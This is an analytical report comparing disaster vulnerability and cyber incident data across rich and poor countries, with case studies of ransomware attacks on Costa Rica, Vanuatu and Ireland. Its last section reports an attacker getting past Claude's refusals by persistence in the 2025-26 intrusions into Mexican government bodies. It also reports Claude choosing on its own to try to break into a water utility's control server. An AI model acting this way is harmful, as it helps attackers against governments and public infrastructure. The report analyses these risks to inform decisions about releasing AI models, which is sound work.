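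The size of the remaining gap depends heavily on the hazard. The table uses figures from Formetta and Feyen, who compare low- and lower-middle-income countries with the rest between 2007 and 2016, and from Teber and colleagues, who compare the least and most developed regions between 1990 and 2020.

| Hazard | Death rate in poorer countries (Formetta and Feyen) | Risk of death in the least developed regions (Teber and colleagues) | Economic loss rate in poorer countries (Formetta and Feyen) |
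|---|---|---|---|
| River and general floods | 1.5 times as high | About 3 times as high (all floods) | 2.2 times as high |
| Coastal floods | About 9 times as high | No separate estimate | 3.2 times as high |
| Storms and wind | About 9 times as high | 8.2 times as high | About 10 times as high |
| Heat waves | Lower | About one-ninth | Too few records |

Formetta and Feyen offer some reasons for the differences. Sea walls are expensive to build and maintain, so a country may need a certain level of wealth to afford them. Wind affects buildings over a wide area, so protecting against it means raising construction standards everywhere.

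The two studies disagree about relative economic losses. Formetta and Feyen find that poorer countries lose almost four times as much as richer ones, relative to the GDP exposed. Teber and colleagues find broadly comparable relative losses at different levels of development, even for floods and storms, where they have the most data. The studies agree that richer regions lose more in absolute terms. In the data of Teber and colleagues, regions of high or very high development suffered 78.4 per cent of the recorded economic losses, while regions of low and medium development suffered 75.3 per cent of the deaths.

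Missing records may explain part of the disagreement. EM-DAT has no economic loss figure for 80.3 per cent of disasters in the least developed regions, compared with 47.8 per cent in the most developed. Teber and colleagues could use only reported losses, and nobody knows whether this makes the average for poor regions look too high or too low overall. It would push the average up if officials there estimate damage only after very large disasters, and down if they count mainly insured property or large buildings and so miss most homes and small farms.

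Death counts are a safer guide, because they are missing no more often for poor regions than for rich ones. The database lacks a death count for 20.3 per cent of disasters in the least developed regions and 27.8 per cent in the most developed. But it omits disasters that nobody reported, and counts of cyber incidents may well have the same problem.

### Disputes over cause

Mercer and Reed (2013), in *Replication of "Economic Development and the Impacts Of Natural Disasters"*, re-examined an influential 2007 study by the economists Hideki Toya and Mark Skidmore. Toya and Skidmore had analysed disasters in 151 countries between 1960 and 2003 and reported fewer deaths in countries with higher incomes, more schooling, more open trade, stronger financial sectors and smaller governments. Mercer and Reed reproduced those results exactly from the original data, then tested whether they held under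 reasonable changes to the method.

One reason to doubt the earlier results was that a few catastrophes could largely determine them. The average disaster in the data killed 290 people, but the median killed 25 and the worst killed 138,865. A second reason was that disasters that rich countries prevent never enter the database, which would make development look less protective than it is. Mercer and Reed used a method that limits the influence of both the smallest and the largest death tolls. They also updated the data, allowed for worldwide changes over time and compared each country with itself in different years.

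None of the development measures had a statistically significant effect on deaths in these stricter tests. The effect of income was still significant when Mercer and Reed allowed for either changes over time or fixed differences between countries, but not when they allowed for both. Most countries have grown richer while forecasts, medicine and international aid have improved everywhere, so it is hard to separate the effect of a country's own growth from that of these shared improvements. The replication therefore weakens the claim that higher income causes fewer deaths, but it does not show that people in poor countries are as safe as people in rich ones.

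Richer countries did suffer less economic damage as a share of GDP, and this relationship was robust. It is partly arithmetic, since the same damage in dollars is a smaller share of a larger economy. But the relationship Mercer and Reed estimate is stronger than arithmetic alone would produce. They suggest that rich countries build better infrastructure, while foreign aid saves lives in poor ones.

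Teber and colleagues found almost the reverse, with a clear gap in deaths and none in relative losses. Their data on deaths are better because, unlike Mercer and Reed, they measured the number of people exposed and the strength of the hazard. Both studies rely on the same patchy database for economic losses, so neither provides strong evidence on them.

Toya and Skidmore concluded that smaller government goes with fewer deaths, though Tol's review of earlier research wrongly lists them among those who found that government spending reduces vulnerability. In the stricter tests of Mercer and Reed's replication, the size of government made no significant difference. Spending is also a poor measure of capacity, since a government can spend a large share of GDP on salaries and subsidies without being able to inspect a dam.

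*Nature, Socioeconomics and Flood Mortality* (Ferreira 2011; later version with Kirk Hamilton and Jeffrey Vincent, 2013) raises a related doubt about reform, using data on 2,194 large floods in 108 countries from 1985 to 2008. Comparisons between countries showed the familiar pattern. Income 10 per cent higher went with about 4 per cent fewer deaths in a flood of the same size, and a one-point improvement on a corruption index from 0 to 6 went with about a fifth fewer. Within each country over time, neither income nor corruption made a significant difference. A country that becomes somewhat richer or less corrupt should not expect its next flood to kill noticeably fewer people, at least not within a year or so.

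But income may lower the toll earlier, by preventing floods. As countries grew richer, they tended to have fewer and smaller floods, probably because they could afford dams and levees. This agrees with Tol's finding that most of the benefit comes from prevention. It also shows a problem with holding the strength of the hazard constant, since comparing floods of equal size leaves out the floods a government prevented. Oddly, countries with less corruption had larger floods. Ferreira suggests that well-run societies sometimes let land flood on purpose after moving people away, as American authorities did with more than 25,000 homes on the Mississippi floodplain after 1993.

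Cevik and Jalles (2023), in *Corruption Kills*, reach a different conclusion. Using data for up to 135 countries between 1980 and 2020, they found that corruption was associated with more disaster deaths even when they compared each country with itself over time. This would be some of the best evidence that bad government causes deaths, but the size of the effect is doubtful. They describe a sixfold difference in deaths between the least and most corrupt countries, but their main coefficient of about 0.02 seems to imply that deaths rise by about 2 per cent for each point on a six-point scale, or about 13 per cent from one end to the other. Their estimate for low-income countries rests on only 25 observations from seven countries, so it is very weak evidence about the states that matter most here.

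Other researchers dispute that the poorest countries always suffer most. Tol lists three studies, by Derek Kellenberg and Mushfiq Mobarak, by Paul Raschky, and by Guangwei Huang, in which harm first rises with income and falls only later. Formetta and Feyen see a possible sign of the same pattern for floods at the lowest incomes. A likely reason is that growth brings people and property into dangerous places before the country can afford to protect them, for example when a port city spreads across a floodplain. If so, a poor country may be most at risk after it has started to modernise. The same could happen with computers, because a government can put its tax records online in a year or two but may need much longer to train people to protect them.

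Together, these studies make it very likely that a hazard of a given strength kills more people in the least developed places. Weak government itself is plausibly an important cause, especially through failures of prevention, but this is much less certain. The disputes also make it risky to use a ratio such as 8.2 as a weight in release decisions.

### From storms to attackers

AI misuse differs from a natural hazard because attackers choose their targets. Weak defences attract some attackers, but so do money and political importance, and the richest targets are often well defended. Suppose a ransomware gang has a one-in-twenty chance of extracting $1 million from a hospital in a wealthy city. Each attempt would bring in $50,000 on average. An attack on a clinic in a poor country would succeed half the time but yield only $20,000, for an average of $10,000. If each attempt costs the gang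 $15,000 in time and equipment, it will attack only the hospital, even though an attack on the clinic is ten times as likely to succeed. If AI cuts that cost to $1,000, attacking the clinic becomes profitable too.

No disaster study could detect such an effect, because rainfall does not depend on what the victims can pay. This invented example leaves out attackers with motives other than money. A foreign intelligence service may want one ministry's files however much the attack costs, and an insurgent group will attack its own government even if richer targets are available.

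Unlike natural hazards, attackers also respond to defences. A criminal who can no longer break into European banks may try banks in West Africa, so better protection in rich countries could make matters worse for others. Cyber statistics are therefore harder to interpret than disaster statistics. If one country suffers more damage per attack, its defences may be worse, or it may have attracted more skilful attackers.

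A second limit is that vulnerability depends on the hazard. Rich countries do much better than poor ones in storms, only somewhat better in river floods, and apparently worse in heat waves. Teber and colleagues warn that resilience to one type of hazard does not guarantee resilience to another. Bangladesh, for example, had begun reducing its cyclone toll decades before hackers stole $81 million from its central bank in 2016. A country's record with floods is therefore a poor guide to how it would handle an AI-assisted attack on its payment system. For an engineered pathogen, measures of pandemic preparedness are more relevant, although they have problems of their own.

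Protection against software harms also costs less to share than protection against disasters, so the comparison may be too pessimistic on this point. Software fixes and warnings can reach Mozambique at almost no extra cost, while a dike in the Netherlands can't protect it. For systems that update themselves, the gap in harm between rich and poor countries could therefore be much smaller than the gap in storm deaths.

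When someone has to install a repair by hand, attackers can study the repair to find the flaw it fixes, then attack everyone who has not yet installed it. This is a further risk, with no parallel in weather forecasting. AI systems that are good at analysing software will probably make such attacks faster. A repair that protects a well-staffed bank within hours may leave a small ministry in more danger for several weeks.

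Disaster protection also took much longer to improve than a developer is likely to wait between stages of a release. Bangladesh's preparations took decades. According to Teber and colleagues, flood death rates in the least developed regions fell by about 61 per cent between 1990 and 2020, but storm deaths there remained four to eight times as high as elsewhere.

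## Cyber incident counts across rich and poor countries

Tol could compare the disaster record with measurements of wind, rain and earthquakes, but cyberattacks have no such independent measure. An intrusion enters the statistics only if the victim notices it and somebody makes it public, and both are probably less likely in a low-capacity state. A low count can therefore mean that a country has few intrusions or that many go unnoticed or undisclosed.

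Despite this problem, the World Bank economist Vergara Cobos (2024) used two databases of publicly disclosed incidents to compare about 190 countries in *Cybersecurity Economics for Emerging Markets*. The book counts as an incident any unauthorised act against a computer system or network that had, or could have had, nationally relevant effects. Rich countries have by far the most recorded incidents, but the number is growing fastest in upper-middle-income countries. The data contain almost nothing about the poorest countries.

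### Collecting incidents from the news

In *The Role of Cybersecurity in Economic Performance*, Vergara Cobos, Cakir and colleagues (2024) describe how they built the World Bank's own database. They started with about 5 million news articles whose headlines contained words such as "ransomware" or "phishing". Software removed identical copies, translated the headlines from 98 languages and grouped reports of the same event. The language model GPT-4 then classified each headline as describing a real incident or something else, such as general advice on passwords. It was right about 88 per cent of the time in a test on 100 headlines. After checking about half of the remaining 40,000 entries by hand, the team had 27,787 incidents in 179 countries between 2017 and 2022.

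Two of their choices probably lower the count for poor countries. If a headline did not show where an incident happened, they assigned it to the country where the article appeared, which shifts incidents towards countries with a large press. They also told GPT-4 to leave out attacks on individuals. This excludes celebrity gossip, but also mobile-money scams that take people's savings, which may be among the most common digital harms in a country with few large computer networks.

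The other database, from the University of Maryland, holds more than 14,000 incidents in 156 countries from 2014 to early 2024. Researchers there checked the entries by hand and recorded each attacker's motive and each victim's industry. The database's sources are mostly in English, and it covers only a third of the countries in sub-Saharan Africa. The Maryland data are a useful but only partly independent check on the World Bank's, because the book's main figures draw on both. The team estimates that 40 to 50 per cent of incidents overlap, so each database evidently lacks many that the other includes.

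### Growth and rates

Recorded cyber incidents grew by an average of 21 per cent a year worldwide between 2014 and 2023, and by 37 per cent in upper-middle-income countries. Much of the growth came in two jumps, of 62 per cent in the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic and about 80 per cent in 2022, when Russia invaded Ukraine.

Averages like these can exaggerate the overall rise. If incidents go up by 80 per cent one year and down by 40 per cent the next, growth averages 20 per cent a year, but the count ends only 8 per cent higher. Steady growth of 21 per cent a year from 2014 to 2023 would have multiplied incidents more than fivefold. But Vergara Cobos also reports that the annual count roughly tripled in countries that started with weak cybersecurity policies and doubled in those that started with strong ones.

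Incidents have also grown at different rates in the two databases since the pandemic began, by 24 per cent a year in the Maryland data but only 4 per cent in the 98-language data. The 98-language data start in 2017, so the growth rates for the whole decade must rest at least partly on Maryland's mostly English sources. Some of the 37 per cent may only reflect increased coverage of countries such as Brazil and Turkey on English-language websites.

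In the table below, the shares come from the 98-language database, and the growth rates and index scores come from the book. The rates per person are rough because each group's population is approximate.

| Income group | Share of recorded incidents, 2017–2022 | Recorded incidents per million people over the six years | Average annual growth, 2014–2023 | Median score for cybersecurity policy, 2024 (out of 100) |
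|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 69.5% | 15 | 22% | 94 |
| Upper-middle | 16.9% | 1.7 | 37% | 66 |
| Lower-middle | 13.1% | 1.2 | 17% | 63 |
| Low | 0.2% | 0.08 | Not reported | 45 |

The last row amounts to about 55 incidents over six years in some two dozen countries with a combined population of roughly 700 million, or about two incidents per country.

Comparing incidents per internet user is fairer than comparing them per person, because people who are offline are harder to attack. In 2023 high-income countries had 1.16 billion internet users and all other countries had 4.25 billion. If 70 per cent of incidents hit high-income countries, as the book estimates, their rate was about 13 times that of other countries per person and 8.5 times per internet user, so adjusting for internet use leaves most of the gap. In the Maryland data, where high-income countries' share of incidents is 76 per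 cent, their rate per user was about 12 times as high.

Rates per person also change which countries stand out. The governments of the United States, Ukraine, Russia, Italy and India have the most recorded incidents, but relative to population the top five are those of Armenia, Montenegro, Estonia, Moldova and Israel. Within Latin America, the World Bank's *Beyond just IT* identifies Central America as the most threatened area per million people, although Brazil and Mexico have the most incidents. Vergara Cobos lists the five most affected countries in each of 14 sectors, both by count and relative to population, and none of these lists includes a low-income country.

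### Missing incidents

The book estimates that more than 40 per cent of incidents worldwide may never become public. This distorts comparisons between countries because disclosure depends on laws and institutions that vary a great deal. American banks must report incidents to their regulators, and India requires organisations to report major ones within six hours. India ranks among the five countries with the most recorded incidents in several sectors, partly because of its size and perhaps partly because of this rule.

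Countries also differ in how well they detect breaches. In the SolarWinds breach, attackers spent months inside several American federal agencies before anyone noticed, even though those agencies had security teams. A ministry with two technicians and no national response team to call may never find out that someone has copied its files.

The types of incident on record suggest that less visible incidents in poorer countries go unrecorded. Public administration accounts for about 36 per cent of recorded incidents in developing countries, which in the book means all those below high income. Information and communications come next, followed by finance. In high-income countries, incidents are spread more evenly across sectors, and health care has the largest share at 16 per cent. About 59 per cent of incidents in developing countries had political motives such as protest or espionage, compared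 with 20 per cent in high-income countries.

Political instability may explain part of this difference, as Vergara Cobos suggests. Weak disclosure rules would also make a country's incidents look more political and more concentrated in government than they are. Anyone can see when protesters take down a government website, but a private company can keep a theft of customer data secret if no law requires disclosure.

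High-income countries probably do suffer more incidents per internet user than the rest of the world, because missing records seem unlikely to explain the whole gap. If 60 per cent of incidents in high-income countries become public, the true rates would be equal only if 7 per cent became public elsewhere. That seems too low for the rest of the world as a whole, which includes countries with an active press, such as Brazil and India.

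The records are weak evidence of how many cyber incidents low-income countries suffer. Their recorded rate per person is nearly 200 times lower than that of high-income countries. Only about a quarter of their people are online, compared with 93 per cent in high-income countries, but this would explain only a three- or fourfold difference, leaving a gap of around fiftyfold. Some of that gap must reflect fewer actual incidents, because an internet user with a basic phone has fewer accounts and systems to attack than one whose bank, employer and doctor all keep records online. Nobody knows how much of it is due to incidents that go unrecorded.

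Missing records weaken some conclusions and strengthen others, as they do with disaster losses.

| Finding | Probable effect of missing records | What this means for the finding |
|---|---|---|
| High-income countries have more incidents per user | Makes the gap look too large | Probably true, but the gap is smaller than it appears |
| Corrupt and unstable countries have more incidents than otherwise similar ones | Makes the gap look too small, if such countries hide or miss more | More secure than it looks |
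| Incidents grow fastest in upper-middle-income countries | Makes growth look too fast, if disclosure there is improving | Less secure than it looks |
| The average recorded incident does more economic damage in developing countries | Makes the damage look too large, if only serious incidents become public there | Less secure than it looks |

The second finding matters most for weak states. Vergara Cobos estimated from 2022 data on 85 countries that those with moderate corruption had about 76 per cent fewer recorded incidents than those with high corruption, after allowing for income group, internet use and other differences. More politically stable countries had about 81 per cent fewer than less stable ones. These are correlations from a single year, and the sample probably leaves out many of the weakest states. Still, a corrupt government is less likely to publicise its own failures, so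 the difference would probably be larger with better records.

Vergara Cobos considers changes in reporting unlikely to explain all of the growth in recorded incidents. That is reasonable for jumps as large as those of 2020 and 2022. It is less convincing for the difference between income groups, because a government that sets up its first incident response team may record more incidents even if the number of attacks stays the same.

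### Low exposure and fast digitisation

Poorer countries have lower incident rates per user, which is consistent with the objection that weak states have little to attack. But these rates depend on how many incidents are disclosed as well as on how exposed each country is. A better test would compare how much each country has online with how well that is protected.

Vergara Cobos attempted such a test with an exposure score and a protection score. The exposure score combines 23 variables, including internet speed, income per person, corruption and past incidents. The protection score is ITU's *Global Cybersecurity Index*, which put Australia in its top tier. Countries earn points for laws, technical measures, organisation, training and international cooperation. The most recent scores are from 2024, and in April 2026 ITU was still inviting countries to take part in the next edition (*Invitation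 to participate in the sixth edition of the Global Cybersecurity Index*, 2026).

Splitting countries at the median of each score gives four groups.

- Most high-income countries have high exposure and high protection. Brazil and Mexico also fall into this group.
- Several middle-income countries have high exposure and low protection, which Vergara Cobos considers the highest relative risk.
- Most low-income countries have low exposure and low protection, and come second in relative risk.
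- The remaining countries have low exposure and high protection, and should be the safest.

The objection is partly right, because low-income countries have low exposure and so are not the group at greatest risk on this test. But the objection does not apply to countries that put their services online quickly without matching defences. The group at greatest risk also differs from the one in the disaster data, where people in the least developed regions were by far the most likely to die.

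Latin America and the Caribbean moved online quickly with weak cyber protection. The share of people online there rose from 48 per cent in 2014 to 76 per cent in 2021, and online sales nearly tripled between 2019 and 2023. The region has the lowest average protection score in the world and the fastest growth in recorded incidents, at 25 per cent a year. Incidents grew almost as fast in Europe and Central Asia, at 24 per cent, although policies there are much stronger. That growth was largely due to the war in Ukraine, so weak policy is not the only possible cause of a rapid rise.

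Low-income countries may follow the same path. In developing countries as a whole, the share of people online rose from about 7 per cent in 2005 to 63 per cent in 2023. Low-income countries' defences are also improving. They gained an average of 24 points on the protection score between 2020 and 2024, compared with 4 points for high-income countries, which had less room to improve. According to Nairametrics' *ITU lists Nigeria among Tier 3 countries in Global Cybersecurity Index 2024* (2024), the average least developed country has now reached the level that many other developing countries had in 2021. A poor country could stay fairly safe if its defences kept ahead of its digital services.

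Both scores have faults that affect weak states in particular. The exposure score includes recorded incidents, and its weights depend partly on how closely each variable follows the global pattern of incidents, so a country that fails to detect attacks may look less exposed than it is. The exposure score also includes corruption and political instability, which disaster researchers would count as vulnerability rather than exposure. A split at the median only ranks countries against each other, so a country in the safer half may still be unsafe.

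The protection score measures what governments have committed to do, and practice can lag far behind, as Australia's case shows. Developing countries are strongest in laws and weakest in training and developing a local security industry. The governments of the United States and Canada each spend more than $30 per person a year on cybersecurity, while those of India and Mexico each spend less than $1, even though Mexico's protection score is above the median.

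The World Bank also groups countries by income, not state capacity, so its upper-middle-income group includes both China and Libya. The finding about middle-income countries suggests a type of state worth examining, but a developer could not use it to identify weak states.

### Incidents and national income

The book estimates that a developing country could have about 1.5 per cent higher GDP per person if it cut its major recorded incidents over a decade from about 50 to about 7. These numbers are roughly the top and bottom quartiles, so the estimate compares a heavily hit developing country with a lightly hit one. For a country with a GDP of $5,000 per person, the gain would be $75 per person a year.

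In the underlying working paper, Vergara Cobos and colleagues compared each country with itself in different years, controlling for shocks that affected the whole world at once and for population, internet use and mobile subscriptions. In the Maryland data, a 1 per cent increase in incidents in a developing country was associated with about 0.014 per cent lower GDP per person. They describe their results as "indicative correlations" and do not claim to have proved that the incidents lowered income.

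This coefficient implies that GDP would be about 2.7 per cent higher if incidents fell from 50 to 7, with a plausible range from 0.4 to 5 per cent. The book's 1.5 per cent is within that range but seems to come from a different version of the model. Without the adjustments for population and digital development, the relationship is much weaker and could be due to chance. In the 98-language data, which cover more of the poorest countries, the relationship has the same direction but is not statistically significant.

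Several things could produce the correlation even if cyberattacks did little economic damage. A civil war lowers income and brings politically motivated attacks. Comparing a country with itself over time does not remove the effect of a war that starts partway through the period. A recession can leave trained programmers without work, and earlier research links educated unemployment to cybercrime, so low income may partly cause the attacks. A government in crisis may also lose control of the press, so more incidents become public in its worst years.

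Other distortions would hide real damage. As a country digitises, it usually grows richer and suffers more attacks, which makes attacks look harmless or even beneficial. The same happens if richer countries disclose more of their attacks. The model also uses the logarithm of the number of incidents, which is undefined for zero. Unless the researchers adjusted for this, the analysis leaves out years with no recorded incident, and the weakest states probably have many such years. An estimate for "developing countries" may then be of little use for judging the harm to Chad or South Sudan.

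In an interview with Daly (2025), Vergara Cobos later estimated that the yearly increase in incidents costs developing countries 0.2 to 0.6 per cent of income per person each year. She said this could already exceed the average annual cost of most natural disasters over the past fifty years. Some newer models try to address reverse causation but still rely on disclosed incidents. Incident counts also give the 2022 attack on Costa Rica, which cost an estimated 2.4 per cent of GDP, the same weight as a much smaller breach.

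There is somewhat better evidence that cybersecurity preparedness helps economic growth. *Who Gains from Cybersecurity Preparedness* (Vergara Cobos, Cakir and Mei Zahav, 2026) compared industries within the same country, which removes the effect of a war or recession that hits all of them equally. In better prepared countries, the industries most vulnerable to cyberattacks grew faster relative to the others. A typical difference in preparedness (one standard deviation) was associated with 1 to 2 percentage points of extra growth a year. The association was slightly stronger in high-income countries, possibly because their governments carry out policies better. This doesn't prove that cybersecurity caused the growth, since well-prepared countries may also have better schools or courts that help the same industries.

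### AI and the volume of attacks

The World Bank's counts end too early to show what AI has changed. The 98-language data end in 2022, just as chatbots came into wide use, and the published growth rates end in 2023. The details Vergara Cobos describes for each incident include the motive and industry, but not whether the attacker used AI.

More recent figures come mainly from security companies. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, a 2026 analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, cites a finding by CrowdStrike that attacks by groups using AI rose 89 per cent between 2024 and 2025. That number would rise even if existing groups adopted AI and attacked no more often than before, so it does not measure growth in attacks as a whole. The analysis gives no breakdown by country income. Security companies also see most clearly what happens to their own customers, and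 ministries in low-capacity states can seldom afford their services. Neither the CrowdStrike figure nor the World Bank data can therefore show whether AI has increased attacks faster in poor countries than in rich ones.

CSIS provides evidence that AI makes cyberattacks cheaper and more likely to succeed. Microsoft found that people were 4.5 times as likely to click on phishing emails written by AI as on traditional ones. Attackers now start scanning for software flaws within minutes of their announcement. CrowdStrike expects moderately resourced groups to gain the most, because they know enough to check what a model produces but used to lack the staff for large campaigns.

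If that is right, the first countries to notice may be those with many services online and few people defending them. Better protection scores would not necessarily spare them. In 2025 and 2026, one operator using Claude Code and ChatGPT broke into nine government agencies in Mexico, which Vergara Cobos places in the well-protected group. Vergara Cobos told Daly that AI could also strengthen basic defences where skilled staff are scarce, but called its net effect unclear.

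## Case reports of cyberattacks on governments with little capacity

Case reports describe what happened after the attackers got in, so they show how much was lost and how long recovery took better than incident counts do. The most fully documented case outside the rich countries is Costa Rica in 2022. The attacks came months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so they show what criminals could already do with ordinary tools.

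### Two attacks on Costa Rica

On 17 April 2022 Conti, a ransomware gang reportedly based in Russia, attacked the servers of Costa Rica's finance ministry. The attack disabled the systems for filing taxes and clearing imports and exports, according to *Costa Rica ransomware attack (2022)*, a case file from CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia. Reuters' *Cyberattack hits Costa Rica ministry, government has to disable services* (2022) reports that the payroll services of the education ministry and the electoral court also went down.

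Three days later the ministry still did not know how far the damage went. Its head of technology, Alicia Avendaño, told a Costa Rican news site that she was waiting for an analysis by Microsoft experts (*Tras más de 72 horas, Hacienda desconoce impacto y alcance del hackeo*, 2022). The ministry had backups that protected its data from permanent loss, but it had no second system to run its services, including those needed to keep ports open, in the meantime.

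Conti demanded $20 million not to publish the data it had stolen, which included citizens' tax returns. The government refused to pay. The gang also stole emails from the weather service, and the attackers targeted 27 public institutions in all. Rodrigo Chaves declared a national emergency on 8 May, the day he became president. It was the first that any government had declared over a cyberattack.

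In the second attack, on 31 May, a gang called Hive hit the Costa Rican Social Security Fund, which runs the public hospitals and clinics and pays pensions and sick leave. The fund shut down all its critical systems, including the national electronic health record. Hive asked for $5 million in bitcoin.

Costa Rican officials later described the effects on health care in a presentation (Council of Europe's *Costa Rica, breve reseña sobre el incidente, tratamiento y respuesta*). The fund's platforms were off for about two months, and patients waited longer for operations, appointments and laboratory results. At the hospital in Ciudad Neily, in the south of the country, the attack infected 120 of 315 computers, tablets and other terminals. Three days after the attack, the national ombudsman asked the fund how it would reschedule lost appointments and whether it had a contingency plan (Defensoría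 de los Habitantes' *Defensoría preocupada por afectación en servicios de salud* (2022)). On 23 June some people were still waiting for sick pay. These accounts don't mention any deaths, but delayed operations can cause harm that nobody links to the attack.

Costa Rica's recovery was slow. The government advanced wages to 3,160 teachers whom it could not pay in the normal way. It reopened the customs system on 24 June, 68 days after the first attack (EY, *Costa Rica reopens Customs Information System*, 2022). In late August it was still restoring the affected ministries one at a time, according to CYE's *Cyberattacks may cost taxpayers more as governments shun ransomware payments* (2022).

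Much of the expertise came from abroad. Microsoft and the governments of the United States, Israel and Spain sent technical help, and Spain's national cryptology centre donated licences for software that protects against known ransomware. Foreign authorities also did policing that Costa Rica could not have done alone. The US State Department offered $10 million for information on Conti's leaders, and in January 2023 German, Dutch and American authorities, working with Europol, shut Hive down.

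Costa Rica also had unusually supportive allies. Paul Rosenzweig, a former senior official in the US Department of Homeland Security who lives in Costa Rica, called the country a test case for what the United States owes friendly governments under attack (NBC News' *Costa Rica, 'under assault' is a troubling test case on ransomware attacks*). A military government in the Sahel or a government under US sanctions would probably get less help.

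### The estimate of 2.4 per cent of GDP

Vergara Cobos took the often-repeated cost of the Costa Rican attacks from a teaching case by Pratim Datta and Thomas Acton. The figure is a loss to the economy of about $30 million a day multiplied by the 56 days the attack lasted (17 April to 11 June), which gives roughly $1.6 billion, or 2.4 per cent of a year's GDP. The World Bank working paper behind the book uses the same daily loss and number of days but gives 2.3 per cent.

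The loss estimate therefore depends on the figure of $30 million a day, which seems to come from business groups in the first days of the crisis. Costa Rica's foreign trade chamber estimated a loss of $125 million in the first 48 hours, and *Costa Rica Ransomware Attack*, an account by the consultancy ASERO, gives $30 million a day after that. Estimates in the local press, which Q Costa Rica reprints, started at $38 million a day.

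The total is probably too high. A two-week delay at the port costs somebody money, but a container's contents keep most of their value. Customs officials also set up a temporary system, so the daily loss should have fallen as traders got used to it. A daily loss of $30 million would be nearly a sixth of what Costa Rica produced on an average day. Eight weeks of such losses should be obvious in the national accounts, yet the economy grew by more than 4 per cent in 2022.

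The estimate is also incomplete because it covers only 56 days, which ended before customs reopened and included less than two weeks of the attack on the health system. Nobody has estimated the cost of the postponed operations or the stolen tax returns.

The $125 million lost in the first two days was about 0.2 per cent of GDP, a heavy loss for a single crime. The total loss was probably between that and 2.4 per cent, and the higher figure should not be used as a typical loss for a developing country.

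### Smaller states, and Ireland

Costa Rica is a stable democracy with a public health system that reaches most of the population, not a low-capacity state. In 2022 it was fairly well run but had poor computer security. The National Cyber Security Index's *Costa Rica* (2026) now ranks it 71st in the world.

Vanuatu, a Pacific state of about 320,000 people, is closer to the countries this question concerns. In early November 2022, just as a new government took office, a cyberattack knocked out the network its ministries shared. Officials lost their email and websites, went back to paper, and used private email accounts for public business. Most services returned after about a month, with Australian help. There is no widely cited estimate of the cost.

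Albania was also attacked that July, after moving nearly all its public services online and closing many of its in-person counters. According to Vergara Cobos, the attack paralysed most of those services, including tax payments and the civil registry, and destroyed sensitive data. Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, said that the attackers had not permanently erased anything, but a government has reason to play down such damage, and outsiders have few ways to check. The United States and Albania blamed Iran, so this was a political attack that paying a ransom would not have ended.

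Ireland is a useful comparison with Costa Rica because Conti attacked both countries and asked each for about $20 million. In May 2021 it hit the Health Service Executive (HSE), which runs Ireland's public health care. *Cybersecurity as it relates to perfusion*, an article on the security of heart-lung machines and other hospital systems, reports that the attack disabled all clinical and non-clinical systems. The government refused to pay, but six days later Conti handed over the decryption key.

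| | Costa Rica, 2022 | Vanuatu, 2022 | Ireland's HSE, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of disruption | 68 days for customs; about two months for health platforms; some repairs unfinished after four months | About a month for most services | About 130 days until nearly all applications worked; many returned sooner |
| Cost as a share of GDP | Between 0.2 and 2.4 per cent | No reliable estimate | About 0.02 per cent (roughly €100 million) |
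| Who did the repair | Government staff, Microsoft, and experts from the United States, Israel and Spain | Government staff with Australian help | HSE staff, hired specialists and Irish soldiers, using the attackers' key |

On these figures, Ireland recovered no faster than Costa Rica, although it was far richer and had the decryption key. The endpoints differ, since Costa Rica's is the reopening of a single customs system and Ireland's is the repair of almost everything, but Ireland's wealth did not lead to a quick recovery. It had not led to good defences either. The HSE was still running tens of thousands of computers on an outdated version of Windows, and the attackers had been inside its network for eight weeks before they struck.

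Much of the large gap in cost comes from what each estimate includes. The Irish figure is mainly what the health service spent, while the Costa Rican figure is a guess at losses across the whole economy, which can be much larger than the direct damage. Vergara Cobos cites research on NotPetya, a destructive program that spread between companies in 2017. That research found that customers of the affected firms lost over $7.3 billion, about four times as much as the firms themselves. Adding indirect losses in that proportion would bring Ireland's total to about 0.1 per cent of GDP, still below the lowest estimate for Costa Rica. Conti also hit different services in the two countries, and closing a customs service stops trade in a way that closing hospital computers does not.

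The accountancy firm Grant Thornton estimated that all cybercrime in Ireland in 2020 cost 2.5 per cent of GDP, a figure Vergara Cobos also cites. This is higher than the Costa Rican figure, but the two estimates use different methods, so they don't show that Ireland has the bigger problem.

These cases show that one criminal group can stop a country from collecting taxes for two months, and that a government can keep good backups and still have to close its services. Costa Rica and Vanuatu both relied on outsiders for the repair, while Ireland could hire most of the specialists it needed. But three or four cases that became famous because they were so bad cannot show that low capacity makes losses larger.

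### Intrusions with the help of AI

The best-documented case of AI-assisted hacking against a government is a series of intrusions into nine Mexican public bodies between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March April 2026* (2026) describes a single operator, while Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* refers to a small group. The Israeli company Gambit Security discovered the intrusions. According to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026), the victims Gambit named include the federal tax authority, the national electoral institute, several state governments, Mexico City's civil registry and Monterrey's water utility.

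Anthropic's Claude did most of the technical work. It searched for weaknesses, wrote programs to exploit them and ran thousands of commands on government networks. Gambit found evidence that the attacker had exploited at least 20 flaws. The attacker used OpenAI's models less, mainly to sort the collected data and advise on what to do next, though OpenAI says its tools refused the attempts that broke its rules. Claude also refused at first, when the attacker asked it to hide traces of the work, but the attacker kept trying until an approach worked. Claude still refused some later requests. Both companies have since banned the accounts.

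The known damage is the theft of about 150 gigabytes of data, including documents relating to 195 million taxpayer records. Mexico has only about 130 million people, so there are fewer victims than records. The attacker seems to have wanted government employees' identities, but Gambit could not say whether anyone had used them. There are no reports that public services stopped.

Some of the supposed victims dispute the story. The electoral institute said it had found no unauthorised access, and the state of Jalisco said only federal networks had been affected. Gambit also had a commercial interest, since it published its findings on the day it announced $61 million in funding. But it had the attacker's conversations with Claude, and a second company has examined part of the evidence.

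*AI in the Breach*, a report by the industrial cybersecurity company Dragos, describes more than 350 files from the intrusion into the Monterrey water utility. The attacker asked Claude to explore the utility's office network. Without further prompting, Claude identified a server that connected this network to the systems that monitor and control water and drainage. It judged the server a valuable target and tried to get in by guessing passwords. The attempts failed, and Dragos found no sign that the attacker ever reached the control systems.

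Dragos found no new techniques in the attack, only well-known ones that Claude applied very quickly, doing in hours what would normally take days or weeks. A skilled team could have carried out the same attack without AI. But this attacker showed no real knowledge of industrial systems and might never have noticed the server that Claude singled out, so they may well have needed the help. This is the important point for a release decision, because many more people have a motive for such an attack, such as a grudge or a debt, than have the skill to carry it out alone.

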